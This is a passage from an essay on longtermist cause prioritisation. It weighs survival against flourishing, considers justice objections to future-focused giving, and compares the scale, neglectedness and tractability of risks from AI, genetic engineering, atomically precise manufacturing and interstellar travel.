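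MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, is more hopeful but still doubts that survival should come first. He thinks people who survive will probably achieve only a small fraction of what they could. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to his essay, approximates the value of the future as

*S* × *F*

where *S* is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century and *F* is the expected value of the future if people do. Suppose *S* is 80% and *F* is 10% of the best achievable. Removing all the risk would raise the total from 8% to 10%. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would achieve the same, and there would be a great deal of room for more.

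MacAskill argues that flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem, though probably harder to make progress on, and gives the two roughly equal priority. His point about size is convincing if *F* is small. But nearly everyone, whatever their religion or politics, can agree that they don't want to die. They would agree much less about what a flourishing future looks like, and a group that tried to guide the world towards its own version might make things worse. Some work serves both aims, such as preventing one company or government from using AI to take permanent control.

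### Money for the future and injustice now

Thorstad writes that longtermism has already drawn donations away from global health and poverty. The loss falls mainly on people who had no say in the decision, a concern related to the complaint that a small, wealthy group has shaped the field. Cremer and Kemp also ask how researchers can prevent anyone from using the catastrophes they study to justify dangerous actions. Some critics of the 2023 statement said it distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions about jobs and policing.

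Shulman and Thornley agree that a government could take concern for the future too far. If it treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad, it might cut pensions and medical care and pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would reject this, and Shulman and Thornley think they would be entitled to. They want governments to fund only what passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus projects, such as refuges, that citizens would willingly support for the sake of later generations. They claim this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy. The claim is plausible if the cheapest measures remove most of the risk that money can remove, but nobody has shown it.

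Some measures both help people now and protect the future. Clinics that can recognise a new disease also treat familiar ones, and poor countries usually suffer most in a pandemic. Rules that make companies test AI systems and report failures could reduce both discrimination and the risk of losing control of those systems. The two goals compete more for a donor with a fixed budget, because the same $5,000 cannot pay for both mosquito nets and AI research.

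### Comparing the four technologies

Effective altruists often compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. These can be written as three factors whose product is the good that an extra dollar does:

(good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources / extra dollar)

The priority a risk should get depends on its scale, tractability and neglectedness. Suppose people spend $200 million a year on making AI safe and $200,000 on studying the risks of atomically precise manufacturing (APM). Another $200,000 would double the APM budget but increase the AI budget by only 0.1%. If the two problems were equally tractable, the extra money would do more good if spent on APM unless the AI problem were about 1,000 times as large. It can therefore be worth funding the first few researchers on a small risk even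 if most of the money should go to a larger one.

| Technology | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Largest in most estimates of extinction risk | Fast-growing field, small compared with AI development | Uncertain, but there are systems to test and companies to regulate |
| Genetic engineering | Smaller for extinction, large for lesser catastrophes | Large health budgets, little aimed at the worst cases | Good, since many defences already exist |
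| APM | Unknown, possibly large if it works | About one full-time strategy researcher in 2022 | Poor for now, though monitoring is cheap |
| Interstellar travel | Very small this century | No dedicated funding that is easy to find | Poor for now, apart from rules on lasers and asteroid deflection |

Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for current spending on reducing any of the four risks. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for a decade of AI safety and governance, and mention $20 million in American government grants for AI safety research as a promising start. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that the American government expected to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017. In the same period, the treaty banning biological weapons had three support staff and a budget of less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical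 weapons had more than 450 staff and about $77 million. A general health budget can therefore be large while the work most relevant to extinction gets very little.

AI and biology attract most of the money partly because the technologies already exist. Researchers can test AI models and study outbreaks, and funders can see within a few years whether a project has worked. Much of the spending on biology also helps against ordinary epidemics, so it is easy to defend to people who think extinction is very unlikely. Spending on AI risks has few such side benefits, but AI developers are moving fast, and several have said that AI could cause extinction. A few large donors also chose these two subjects early, and the researchers trained with their money have since attracted more.

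The case for putting AI first is strongest for people who think AI poses a high risk and expect an aligned superintelligence to end the time of perils. Those who find the superforecasters' estimates more convincing, or who count only people alive today, have good reason to put biological defences first. These defences protect against smaller disasters that are much more likely, and buying can start immediately.

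Safety work on atomically precise manufacturing gets almost no money because a large programme would have no machines to test and no industry to regulate. A few people could still follow protein design and other possible routes to the technology, and warn others if progress sped up. This would cost so little that even a small chance of earlier warning could justify it.

Reducing the risks from interstellar travel can wait longer than reducing those from the other three technologies. People a century from now will know far more about fast craft and distant settlements, and will probably be richer. Launch lasers and methods for redirecting asteroids are exceptions because they could be used as weapons. Diplomats could include both in existing talks on weapons in space without treating interstellar travel as a separate cause.
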